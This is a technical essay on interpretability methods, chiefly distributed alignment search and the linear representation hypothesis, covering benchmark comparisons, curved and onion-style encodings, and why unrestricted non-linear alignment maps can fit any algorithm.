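$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^{\top}(A\gamma)=\lambda^{\top}A^{-1}A\,\gamma=\lambda^{\top}\gamma.$$

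The transformation maps lines to lines and planes to planes, but it can change the angle between two lines to almost anything. We therefore can't determine from the probabilities which concepts are perpendicular in the ordinary sense.

Park and colleagues respond by defining another geometry, with what they call the causal inner product. They require it to make two concepts perpendicular whenever the concepts are causally separable, meaning that each can vary freely without the other, as language and gender can. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives an explicit form,

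$$\langle u,v\rangle_C = u^{\top}Mv,$$

where M is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the token vectors. Using M amounts to whitening the space, that is, stretching and shrinking it until the vectors vary equally in every direction.

We can see the effect in the two-neuron network whose hidden state was pu + qv, with u = (1, 0) and v = (0.5, 0.87). Those directions are 60 degrees apart, so no rotation could separate p from q. If p and q are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the inverse covariance of the hidden states is

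$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.58\\ -0.58 & 1.67\end{pmatrix},$$

and uᵀMv = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. After whitening, the two directions are perpendicular and a rotation can separate them. The whitening and the rotation together form a general linear map. So when DAS allows only rotations of the original activations, it assumes that variables lie in linear subspaces and also that ordinary right angles separate them.

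Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the point more generally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. None of the common formulations of the hypothesis requires an inner product, but much of the evidence for it uses one, for example by comparing the angles between directions. This matters more in some parts of a network than in others. An attention head compares a "query" vector from one token with "key" vectors from others, and any invertible linear transformation of the queries leaves the network's output unchanged if the keys undergo a compensating one. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different angles between their query vectors or between their key vectors, and DAS could find a variable in one network and miss it in the other. The usual method of encoding token positions restricts these transformations, but not enough to make the angles meaningful.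 The transformations don't affect the residual stream, where most searches with DAS take place.

Later work also questioned how far the formalization extends. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that it depends on pairs of single tokens that differ only in the concept, which are hard to find for complex or context-dependent concepts, so they estimate a direction from differences between activations instead. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and others extend the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a word names an animal, and check it on more than 900 related concepts. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critical response, reports that the predicted right angles appear practically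 everywhere, including where they should not. Even random directions are almost perpendicular in spaces with thousands of dimensions, so a right angle is weak evidence that two concepts are separate.

The case for linearity is stronger than the case for perpendicularity. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, describes an "all-or-none" theorem. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds in all models that give the same probabilities or in none of them. The property then depends on what the model predicts rather than on the coordinates it uses to compute.

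### Why training might produce linear concepts

Park and colleagues define what it means for a concept to be linear, but don't explain why a trained model should have such concepts. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on a simplified model of language. In this simplified model, each next token corresponds to a list of binary concepts, whose values can all be read off the token. A context may fix only some of these concepts. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so either "king" or "queen" could follow. The language model learns a vector f(d) for each context d and a vector g(c) for each combination of concepts c, and predicts the token from their products as in the formula above.

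Their simplest result needs only a few lines of algebra. Let Δ_c be the change in the token vector when one concept, say gender, switches value and the others stay as they are in c. For any context that leaves gender open, f(d)ᵀΔ_c is the logarithm of the predicted odds between the two genders. Suppose training has made these odds the same for every combination of the other concepts. Then for any two combinations c and c′,

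$$f(d)^{\top}(\Delta_c-\Delta_{c'})=0.$$

The difference vectors from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" can differ only in directions perpendicular to all these context vectors. The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it is too strict for real language.

A second explanation depends on gradient descent. If a context fixes the gender as female, the male word should have probability zero. The exponential formula can only approach zero, so training keeps increasing f(d)ᵀΔ_c. This problem has the same form as training a classifier to separate two groups of points, where gradient descent is known to converge to the direction with the widest margin. If the context vectors are held fixed, that direction is the same for every combination of the other concepts, so all the difference vectors gradually align. If training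 also adjusts the context vectors, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equal in length, the differences between context vectors align with them too.

Simulations support this account. Jiang and colleagues trained models with as many dimensions as concepts on random probability distributions over three to seven concepts. Difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.97 or higher, and those for different concepts were close to perpendicular. In the language model LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of a sentence matched the corresponding difference between tokens better than it matched unrelated concepts. The cosines were much lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts need not be one-dimensional, which may be part of the reason.

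The explanation doesn't depend on the transformer architecture, but it covers only a small part of the training problem. The result about gradient descent considers only contexts that fix exactly one concept. The theory also has no intermediate layers, because f and g are lookup tables. It therefore explains only why concepts that distinguish one next token from another might be linear in the final comparison. DAS usually searches earlier layers for variables that don't correspond to any next token, such as whether a price is above the lower bound. A network could compute such a variable in a non-linear form and still have a linear final step.

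### What probes and steering add

Direct evidence from trained networks covers more layers and more kinds of concept. *Beyond the Black Box* reports that Gurnee and Tegmark found linear representations of places and dates in language models, and that Marks and Tegmark found a direction that distinguishes true statements from false ones across different topics. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* adds sentiment, gender and refusal, and notes that intervening along such directions also changes the model's behavior.

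The interventions are important because a probe shows only that a linear function can recover the concept, and the network may never use that function. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes a related distinction for image models. Linear probes have separated classes in many modern models, but this does not guarantee a consistent direction along which an experimenter can change a concept. DAS trains and tests its directions by intervention, so it gives more relevant evidence for our purpose than a probe. By this test, DAS found the equality relations in small networks and the price comparisons in Alpaca. Researchers have compared DAS with simpler linear methods to learn how much of this success is due to the network and how much to the search.

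### CausalGym: one direction at a time

Arora and colleagues built CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 mostly grammatical tasks. Each task has pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". For each method, the experimenters find one direction, swap the component along it between the two sentences, and measure how far the prediction shifts from the base's word y_b to the source's word y_s. The score is

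$$\ln\left(\frac{p(y_b\mid b)}{p(y_s\mid b)}\cdot\frac{p^{*}(y_s\mid b,s)}{p^{*}(y_b\mid b,s)}\right),$$

where p is the probability before the swap and p* the probability after it. A score of zero means no effect, and a score of 3.7 means that the odds have shifted by a factor of about 40.

The researchers trained each direction on 400 pairs and tested it on 100 others, using the Pythia models, a family of language models that share the same training data. For each layer they took the best position in the sentence, then averaged the results over layers. The table compares DAS with a linear probe and with the difference between the two classes' mean activations. Selectivity, explained below, corrects the effect for a method's ability to produce arbitrary answers.

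| Model size | Effect: DAS | Effect: probe | Effect: means | Selectivity: DAS | Selectivity: probe | Selectivity: means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS has by far the largest effect at every model size. But it is the only one of the seven methods tested that trains on the model's output, so it may find directions that push the output towards the desired word without encoding the grammatical feature. To check for this, Arora and colleagues replaced the two correct words with "dog" and "give" and ran each method again. A method's selectivity is its effect on the real task minus its effect on this control task. DAS is the most selective method only in the smallest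 models. The probe is more selective than DAS from 160 million parameters upwards, and in the largest model even the simple difference of means is.

The probe and DAS nevertheless largely agreed on where the feature was. In a sentence beginning "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", both found the negation at "that" in early layers, at "has" in the middle layers, and at "landed" in later layers, where the model uses it to predict "any". This agreement is better evidence for a linear encoding than the size of either score, because the probe is trained without using the effects of swaps, which are DAS's only training signal.

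Linear discriminant analysis, the fourth method that trains on labels, did surprisingly badly. It finds the direction that best separates two classes, allowing for how much the activations vary within each class. In the 1-billion-parameter model its effect was 0.29, compared with 0.03 for a random direction and 3.17 for the difference of means. This is probably because it favors directions along which the activations vary little, so swapping along them hardly changes the activations. Yao and colleagues explain why reading and writing directions differ in principle. If we transform the activations by a matrix A, a vector v that we add to them becomes Av, but a vector w that we use to read them becomes A⁻ᵀw. The two transform the same way only if A is a rotation or reflection. This matters for DAS, which reads and writes along the same direction.

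### MIB: other ways of choosing the features

*MIB* compares DAS with methods that choose among features fixed in advance, which are individual neurons, principal components or the features of a sparse autoencoder. Each of these methods uses swaps to train a mask that selects the features belonging to the variable. The remaining baseline swaps the whole vector.

In the multiple-choice tasks, the variable is the position of the correct answer. If the source's correct answer is in second place, swapping that position into the base should make the model give the letter of the base's second choice. The table shows IIA in percent for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first task asks for the color of an object described in the question. The second, ARC (Easy), has school science questions. The last two columns use the *RAVEL* questions about cities.

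| Method | Position, colors | Position, science | Continent | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) |
| Mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) |

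Averaged over layers, DAS scores best in every comparison on the benchmark except one, which involves the carry in addition. Its lead at the best single layer is often smaller. On the science questions it is one point ahead of principal components, and for the letter of the correct answer, swapping the whole vector reaches 100% in both models tested, compared with 94% and 99% for DAS. Swapping the whole vector works here because in some layers the answer letter is the only thing at that token that affects the output, so there is nothing to separate it from. When GPT-2 has to name the right person, a task scored by error, DAS and the neuron mask are almost equal for the position of the repeated name (2.20 and 2.22), but DAS has a lower error for its identity (2.08 and 2.35).

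*MIB* concludes that directions that combine neurons are generally better units than single neurons. Its comparison supports this, although only DAS learns its features from the results of swaps, and the masks choose from a fixed list. The comparison is much weaker evidence on whether variables are encoded linearly. Neurons and principal components are directions, and a sparse autoencoder adds each feature along a fixed direction, so a variable on a curved surface would be a problem for every method in the table.

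Only later work tested alternatives, such as the non-linear projections that did well in the competition described by Arad and colleagues. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activation space into regions and describes each by its own local directions. It claims to locate variables better than the supervised methods do, though its discussion of the results says more cautiously that the method is often competitive with them. If such results hold up, DAS leads in the table more because it is trained on swaps than because a single linear subspace is superior.

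### Evidence from searches that can only find linear encodings

Most of this evidence comes from methods that can find only linear representations. A linear probe finds concepts that a linear function can read, and DAS finds variables that a linear subspace can carry. A failed search is hard to interpret, because the variable may be non-linear, absent, or in another layer, and researchers have less reason to publish it. The many published successes therefore show that many variables have linear encodings, but not what share of all variables do.

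CausalGym, for example, takes the linear representation hypothesis as a premise. Arora and colleagues cite it as part of their reason for testing only single directions. Their results can therefore show that one linear method works better than another, but not that linear methods find everything the network uses. They say that non-linear methods still need testing.

The evidence is only partly circular, because linear methods can fail and often do. DAS found the equality relations in the small networks but not the first object, and it could not separate the attributes of verbs in Llama2-7B. Because DAS cannot find every variable in every network, each success on new inputs is some evidence about one variable in one network. The circularity affects the generalization from these successes to the claim that networks store their variables linearly. To test that claim, researchers need to check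 whether linear methods find variables that they know by other means a network uses.

### The value of a search that can fail

A non-linear map can compute a variable that the network has not, which is a reason to restrict the search regardless of how common linear encodings are. Suppose that at some layer the network stores only a and b and has not yet computed their product s. The non-linear map from (a, b) to (a, ab) would still give us a coordinate for s, because the map itself does the multiplication. An experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the network had computed s by that layer. A rotation can't multiply two activations, so restricting the search to rotations prevents this particular mistake. Sutter and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain assumptions, a search with no restriction on the map can align any network with any algorithm.

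This is a reason to search a small family of maps, but not linear ones in particular. Searching only among individual neurons would be stricter, and one could also choose a small family of curved maps. The reason to prefer linear maps is that the next layer begins by multiplying the vector by a matrix, so it could read the same directions as W in its first step. An alignment found by DAS therefore requires no decoding more complicated than what the network can do immediately. Even so, a linear map can itself compute part of an algorithm. Because linear maps can add and subtract, a rotation may find a variable that is the sum of two others in a layer that stores only those two.

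The restriction is also looser in larger layers, because specifying a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes k(d − k) numbers. A subspace with half the dimensions of a 16-neuron layer takes 64 numbers. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a single direction takes 4,095, and a subspace with half the dimensions takes about 4.2 million. In Geiger and colleagues' control with untrained networks, the IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer had orders of magnitude more neurons than the input's 16 numbers. In a large enough layer, random structure contains usable directions by chance. Restricting the search to linear subspaces therefore makes a false success less likely but doesn't rule it out.

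Restricting the search to linear subspaces makes a high IIA stronger evidence that a network uses a variable, because the search could have failed. It also makes a low IIA weaker evidence that the network doesn't use it, since the variable may have an encoding that DAS could never find. An experimenter who wants to show that a network doesn't use a variable therefore has to justify the restriction, which requires the linear representation hypothesis to be true.

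### Which version of the hypothesis DAS needs

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are universal, scalable and disentangled directions, "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. It accepts that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well over a useful range. DAS does not need all features to be linear. A search for E₁ can succeed even if the network stores many other variables in curved shapes, provided that the swap does not change them.

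Yao and colleagues show that the versions also differ on what kind of object a feature is. On one view, it is a displacement, a fixed vector that takes the activation from one value of the concept to another. On a second view, it is a linear function that reads the concept's value from the activation. On a third, known as superposition, the whole activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a coefficient. On a fourth, a feature may be a subspace with several dimensions. Researchers easily slip from one view to another. Yao and colleagues cite a well-known study of how language models refuse requests, in which the researchers estimated one vector and used it in two ways. The vector's length mattered when they added it to the activations, but only the line it spans mattered when they removed the activations' component along it. They reported both results as evidence for a single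 refusal direction.

DAS needs the subspace version, which only requires the subspace to be linear and allows any arrangement of values inside it. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as points around a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday then points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no fixed displacement means "one day later", and no single direction is enough. But the circle lies in a plane, and swapping the component in that plane replaces one day with another. Similarly, suppose a binary variable is True when a coordinate is 0 and False when it is 1 or −1. A linear probe on the coordinate would fail because no single threshold separates True from False, but swapping the coordinate still carries the variable's value from source to base.

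In another respect, DAS requires more than the usual hypothesis. The subspace must contain what the later layers use to determine the variable, and the space perpendicular to it must contain everything else those layers need from the base. A variable can be linear under any of the four views and still fail this condition, as p and q did when their directions were 60 degrees apart.

Superposition makes exact separation harder still. A layer with d dimensions has room for at most d perpendicular directions, but *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of linearly represented features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if linear functions must be able to read them. Most of these directions must overlap slightly, so a swap along one also transfers small amounts of others. DAS can still work if these amounts are too small to change the output,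 or if the other features don't differ between the base and the source. The condition therefore concerns one variable, at one place in one network, over the experimenter's inputs.

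## What a linear subspace misses, and how a miss shows

DAS can find a variable whose encoding is curved, as the weekday circle showed. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) plots the language model Mistral 7B's activations for the seven days in the plane where they vary most. The days lie near the corners of a heptagon. "Very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

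If the later layers respond to the nearest corner, swapping the whole plane unambiguously gives the right answer for all 42 ordered pairs of different days, while swapping along the line through the center and one corner does so for only 14. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) note that the linear representation hypothesis includes two claims, that features are linear and that they are one-dimensional. The weekday circle contradicts only the claim that features are one-dimensional.

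The same holds for other shapes. If a variable has n values and each value adds a fixed vector to the state, the differences between those vectors span at most n − 1 dimensions, and a swap depends only on those differences. Seven days therefore need at most six dimensions, however the network arranges them. The arrangement is in dispute. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B on 6,720 prompts that split confidence between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." DAS would work with either a ring or spokes, provided the later layers need no other information from the dimensions the shape occupies.

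### Sums on several circles

*Arithmetic in the Wild* used DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. At the last token, just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, IIA was above 95% for both the month in the question and the number to add. Just after that block, IIA for the answer was about 100%. The best subspaces had eight dimensions for months and weekdays, and 16 for hours and plain addition.

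The encoding inside these small flat subspaces is curved. The network represents a sum n partly by its position on several circles, with coordinates

$$\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100.$$

Each circle takes up at most two dimensions, so all six fit in 12. The researchers could change the answers by moving the state around these circles, but they had to enlarge the radius tenfold. The later layers therefore probably use other information as well.

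None of these circles has a period of 12. The researchers did find a circle of months in Llama at the token that names the month, but at the last token they could not reliably find one until layers 22 to 25, after the network had computed the answer in layer 18. They then swapped the relevant subspace between tasks. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months tends to produce February, the month that corresponds to 14. Copying it from "six months after August" into an addition problem tends to produce 14 or, oddly, 114. The swaps into addition problems gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

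So the subspace that DAS had found for the answer month held a number, which later layers converted into a month. A swap copies whatever the subspace contains, and the resulting IIA does not measure the shape of those contents. The circle of months was a poor guide to the algorithm because the network did not use it for the addition.

### Straight paths and curved surfaces

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that experimenters should follow the curves. They used the same Llama model, with questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each possible answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the network's state from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

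Along the curve, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-neighboring days, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any day. The researchers measured how far the outputs strayed from those the network gives without intervention. For weekdays the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line, and for ages it was 5.21 and 13.49. They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the output change naturally. The paths they found followed the curve more closely than a straight line did.

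These results are less of a problem for DAS than they may seem. If the subspace contains the whole curve, a swap replaces one point on the curve with another, without moving along a path between them. The result lands between the two points only if the swap transfers just part of the difference, either because k is too small or because the soft mask of Boundless DAS is still blending the two states during training. This is an inference, since Wurgaft and colleagues tested steering rather than swaps, and changed only the answers, not the intermediate variables that DAS is usually used to find.

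A surface that holds two variables is harder to handle. In another experiment, the language model read random walks on a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words, and its activations formed a roughly dome-shaped surface with one point for each place on the grid. On a dome, the vector for one step sideways changes with the vertical position. Swapping the whole surface copies both coordinates, but no fixed set of directions encodes only the horizontal one. Steering along the surface did change one coordinate with little effect on the other. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore propose using coordinates on such surfaces as the units of causal analysis.

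### A product of two variables

The product s = ab from the discussion of transformers is a simpler case of the same difficulty. The two coordinates hold a and b, each 1 or −1, and the later layers use a and s. None of the swaps we tried reliably replaced s while keeping a.

Swapping only the second coordinate gives the right result for 8 of the 16 pairs of base and source, and so does swapping the whole plane. A swap that did nothing would also score 8. (If the later layers needed only s, the plane would be a perfectly good alignment.)

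We could still try a line at another angle θ. The result depends on how the later layers compute s. Suppose they use the two units described earlier, so that s counts as 1 when |a + b| is above 1 and as −1 when it is below, and suppose they read a from the sign of its coordinate. Let the base be (1, 1), and let q = cos θ (cos θ + sin θ).

- With the source (−1, −1), which has the same s, a should stay positive. The swap changes it to 1 − 2q, so q must be below ½.
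- With the source (−1, 1), which has the other s, |a + b| should fall below 1. The swap changes a + b to 2 − 2q, so q must be above ½.

No angle meets both conditions, so no subspace isolates s. Yet a line at 55 degrees gives the right result for 14 of the 16 pairs, an IIA of 88%. The margins are narrow, and in one of the correct cases a is only 0.06 instead of 1. A search for a variable that has no subspace of its own can therefore score far above chance, and an experimenter might easily attribute the missing 12% to imperfect training.

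### Two tokens on one line

A network can also use the same directions for two variables and distinguish them only by size. Suppose it stores a sequence of two tokens as

$$h = 1.0\,e(\text{first token}) + 0.1\,e(\text{second token}),$$

where the tokens are A and B, with e(A) = (1, 0) and e(B) = (0, 1).

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| A A | (1.1, 0) |
| A B | (1.0, 0.1) |
| B A | (0.1, 1.0) |
| B B | (0, 1.1) |

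The network can recover both tokens one after the other. For the state (1.0, 0.1), the first coordinate is larger, so the first token is A. Subtracting 1.0 × e(A) leaves (0, 0.1), so the second token is B.

All four states lie on one line. Changing the first token from A to B adds (−1, 1), and changing the second from A to B adds (−0.1, 0.1), the same direction at a tenth of the length. If A B is the base and B A is the source, swapping only the second token should give A A, which raises the first coordinate from 1.0 to 1.1. But the source's first coordinate is 0.1, so the state would have to move away from the source. Projecting the difference onto a subspace can shorten its component along this line but never reverse it, so no choice of directions or of k will work. A linear probe for the second token also fails, because that token alternates between A and B along the line.

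### Onion codes in recurrent networks

Csordás and colleagues found codes of this kind in trained networks. They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and keep a single state vector. At each step, gates determine how much of each coordinate the new token overwrites. The networks had to read a sequence of up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat it. While repeating the sequence, each network received its own previous output as input.

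The researchers trained networks with 48 to 1,024 coordinates on a million sequences, then searched each network's state at the end of the input for the token at each input position. They used a version of DAS that learns which rotated coordinates belong to which position, so they didn't have to choose k by hand. When this failed on the smaller networks, they tried variables that hold pairs of neighboring tokens.

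In the smallest networks, they then noticed that all the gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on, which suggested that these networks mark position by scale. In the largest, individual gates closed sharply at different times, leaving each token in its own coordinates. To test the idea, they learned one vector E for each token and one set of scaling factors sⱼ for each position j, dominated by a term that grows or shrinks exponentially with j. Replacing the token at position j then means computing

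$$h' = h + s_j \circ \big(E[\text{new}] - E[\text{old}]\big).$$

The code is called an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to read the next. The table gives the share of interventions after which the network produced the whole predicted sequence, averaged over five runs.

| Coordinates | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the task itself | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
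| Subspace for each token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each pair of neighbors | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion intervention | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In the two smallest networks, linear swaps almost never work, while the onion intervention usually does. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers specify which tokens the onion intervention removes and inserts, whereas a swap takes the new value from the source's activations. The scaling is still essential, since accuracy was only 21% with its main factors fixed at 1.

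DAS might also have failed because the networks were too small. As a control, Csordás and colleagues trained networks that did not receive their previous output while repeating the sequence. These networks cannot peel the onion, because the previous output determines what to subtract. With 64 coordinates, the network solved the task, and linear swaps of neighboring pairs reached 0.95. DAS can therefore find subspaces in a network of that size when they exist. The control is less helpful for 48 coordinates, because that network did worse on the task and the same swaps reached only 0.18.

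The onion intervention also works well on the large networks, which have a separate subspace for each token, so its success alone doesn't show that a network lacks a linear encoding. The evidence that the small networks lack one is the combination of a working onion intervention, failed linear swaps and a control in which linear swaps succeed.

The number of available dimensions may explain the difference. Giving each of 30 symbols its own direction at each of nine positions would take 270 directions, whereas an onion code needs 30. Large language models also have to fit many features into relatively few dimensions, so Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise there, but they didn't test this. An onion code is seriously limited, though, because the network can read it only in order, which suits repeating a sequence but not looking up an arbitrary item.

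### The missing carry

Onion codes were soon suggested as a possible explanation for a failure in a large language model. *MIB* includes a test on two-digit addition, which Llama-3.1-8B gets right 96% of the time. The high-level model is the school method, which adds the ones digits, stores a carry of 1 if they total ten or more, and adds the carry to the tens digits. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, replacing the base's carry of 1 with the source's carry of 0 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

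DAS reached an IIA of 65% in Llama at the best layer and averaged 54% across layers. Swapping the whole vector reached 45% at best. In Gemma-2-2B, which reads numbers one digit at a time, DAS reached 35%, and *MIB* describes those results as no better than chance.

Even the 65% is probably too high. Half of the pairs were random, and the researchers chose the other half so that the carry would differ while much else stayed the same. In one example, the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71. Without its carry, 17 + 75 gives 82, which is also the correct answer to 11 + 71, so a swap that copies the source's entire answer passes. On pairs like this, the carry seemed to appear at the last token in the middle layers, but *MIB* attributes this to the tens digit of the answer. The search failed completely on random pairs.

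### Working out why a search failed

The low score has several possible explanations, and each calls for a different test. Training may have gone badly, the subspace may have been the wrong size, or the search may have missed the right place. The network may also do the addition in some other way, or store the carry in a form that no rotation can isolate.

Poor training is the easiest explanation to check. *MIB* trained for one pass over about 30,000 pairs and did not search exhaustively for the best settings. An experimenter can train for longer, try other learning rates and seeds, and check whether IIA is also low on the training pairs. They can also run the same code on a variable known to be present or, as Csordás and colleagues did, on a comparable network that stores the variable linearly. In Llama, DAS can find the sum of two numbers in a 16-dimensional subspace, the same size *MIB*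 used for the carry, so the method can work on both this model and addition.

The subspace may still be the wrong size for this variable, and *MIB* tried only one size. To find out, one can train with several values of k and score the pairs where the answer should change separately from those where it should not. If 16 dimensions are too few, a larger subspace should do better on the first group without doing worse on the second. If the variable has no subspace of its own, improving accuracy on one group tends to reduce it on the other. In the product example, going from the best line to the whole plane reduced the number of correct pairs from 14 of 16 to 8.

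*MIB* searched every layer, but only at the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt. Llama processes tokens from left to right, so it can't compute the carry before the second number, and the only other tokens that could hold it are those between the two that *MIB* searched. A quick first test is to swap whole vectors there, using inputs that differ in their carry, and see whether the answer changes. The carry could also exist only inside a feed-forward block. *Arithmetic in the Wild* traced most of layer 18's addition to 28 neurons in one such block. Anything those neurons compute that is used up within the block would never appear in the residual stream, where *MIB* looked, so a thorough search has to include the neurons' activations.

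The behavior of the same 28 neurons suggests that Llama may not use a carry. The neurons form groups, and each group computes the sum on the circle for one period by adding the two numbers' angles. On the circle with period 10, adding 7 and 5 gives 2, which is the last digit of 17 + 25. On the circle with period 100, adding 17 and 25 gives 42, so the tens digit is already right. The network never has to check whether 7 + 5 is ten or more. When the researchers switched off the 28 neurons, accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%, but it fell only to 86% when they instead switched off all the other neurons in that block.

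To compare this explanation with the school method, an experimenter needs pairs for which the possible variables predict different answers, such as the pair 17 + 25 and 30 + 47.

| If the swapped subspace holds | Answer to 17 + 25 after the swap |
|---|---|
| The carry | 32 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 72 |
| The whole sum | 77 |

If a subspace trained for the carry actually holds the tens digit, it should often give 72. The main experiments in *Arithmetic in the Wild* don't test for a carry, and their addition prompts have the form "a+b=", while those in *MIB* are worded questions. So those experiments don't rule out that Llama also computes a carry. But since DAS finds the sum so easily, a wrong algorithm seems to me a more likely explanation than a hidden carry.

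*MIB* mentions two possibilities, that the models have no carry variable or that they store it non-linearly, perhaps as an onion. A low IIA supports the second by elimination only if the experimenter has ruled out all the other explanations. To get direct evidence, the experimenter would need to make a specific guess about the code, such as one based on the network's gates or weights, then build an intervention from it and test that on new inputs. They would also check that the intervention fails when its essential part is missing, as in the fixed-scaling test, which gave 21%.

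A better score from a flexible map, such as the non-linear ones in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe, is weaker evidence, because Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps can align any network with any algorithm. Much less flexible maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a spurious alignment for two-digit addition using linear maps only slightly more expressive than rotations.

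## Relaxing the restriction: non-linear alignment maps

Letting gradient descent learn a non-linear alignment map could help find variables that a network stores as a product or an onion code. But Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map is unrestricted, the search can succeed for any algorithm that solves the task, regardless of how the network solves it.

### Five assumptions

The theorem covers interchange interventions, including swaps of several variables in one run. It guarantees that some alignment map makes the network give the algorithm's answer after every such swap, if five assumptions hold:

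- The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images meet this condition. Vectors of arbitrary real numbers, such as the objects in hierarchical equality, do not.
- The layers are injective: no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer still contains all the information about the input. The paper proves that a transformer with random weights has this property with probability 1, ignoring rounding errors.
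- Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some state of the layer makes the later layers give that answer, without a tie. Some language models may be unable to produce certain tokens, but this seems to be rare in practice.
- The order of computation matches. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
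- The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when there are no swaps.

None of these assumptions says anything about how the network arrives at its answers.

### A map that works as a lookup table

The two-neuron network for logical "and" is small enough to show how the proof works. One algorithm for "and" first computes M, which is True when p and q match, and then outputs True if p and M are both True. This algorithm is correct on all four inputs, but there is no sign that the network uses it.

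No rotation can align M with this network. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, the algorithm keeps p = 1 from the base, takes M = True from the source and outputs True. Swapping along the best possible line in the network gives a score of −0.45, which means False. Swapping the whole plane gives the source's answer, which is also False.

An unrestricted map can succeed. We number the four inputs and use each input's number for both of its new coordinates.

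| Input (p, q) | M | Hidden state | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | True | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | False | (−0.34, 0.94) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | False | (0.94, 0.34) | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | True | (0.60, 1.28) | (4, 4) |

The first coordinate is assigned to M, and the second is the remainder. Each coordinate alone identifies the input, so the first determines M. It also determines everything else about the input, which the definition of an alignment allows.

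For the base (1, 0) and the source (0, 0), swapping M gives the coordinates (1, 3). No input has these coordinates, so we can choose which hidden state they stand for. The 1 identifies the source and the 3 identifies the base, so we know the algorithm would output True. We assign (1, 3) to a hidden state for which the network outputs True, such as (5, 5).

There are 12 such mixed pairs. The algorithm outputs True for three of them, which get the hidden states (5, 5), (6, 6) and (7, 7). The other nine get (−1, −1), (−2, −2) and so on down to (−9, −9), where the network outputs False. We can match up the other points of the plane in any way that keeps the map invertible. With only 16 points to fix, the map can be smooth, so requiring smoothness would not rule out this construction.

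The IIA is now 100% over all 16 pairs, but only because the map carries out the algorithm itself. It computes M, combines it with p, and selects a hidden state that already produces the right answer. The network only has to output True at (5, 5) and False at (−1, −1).

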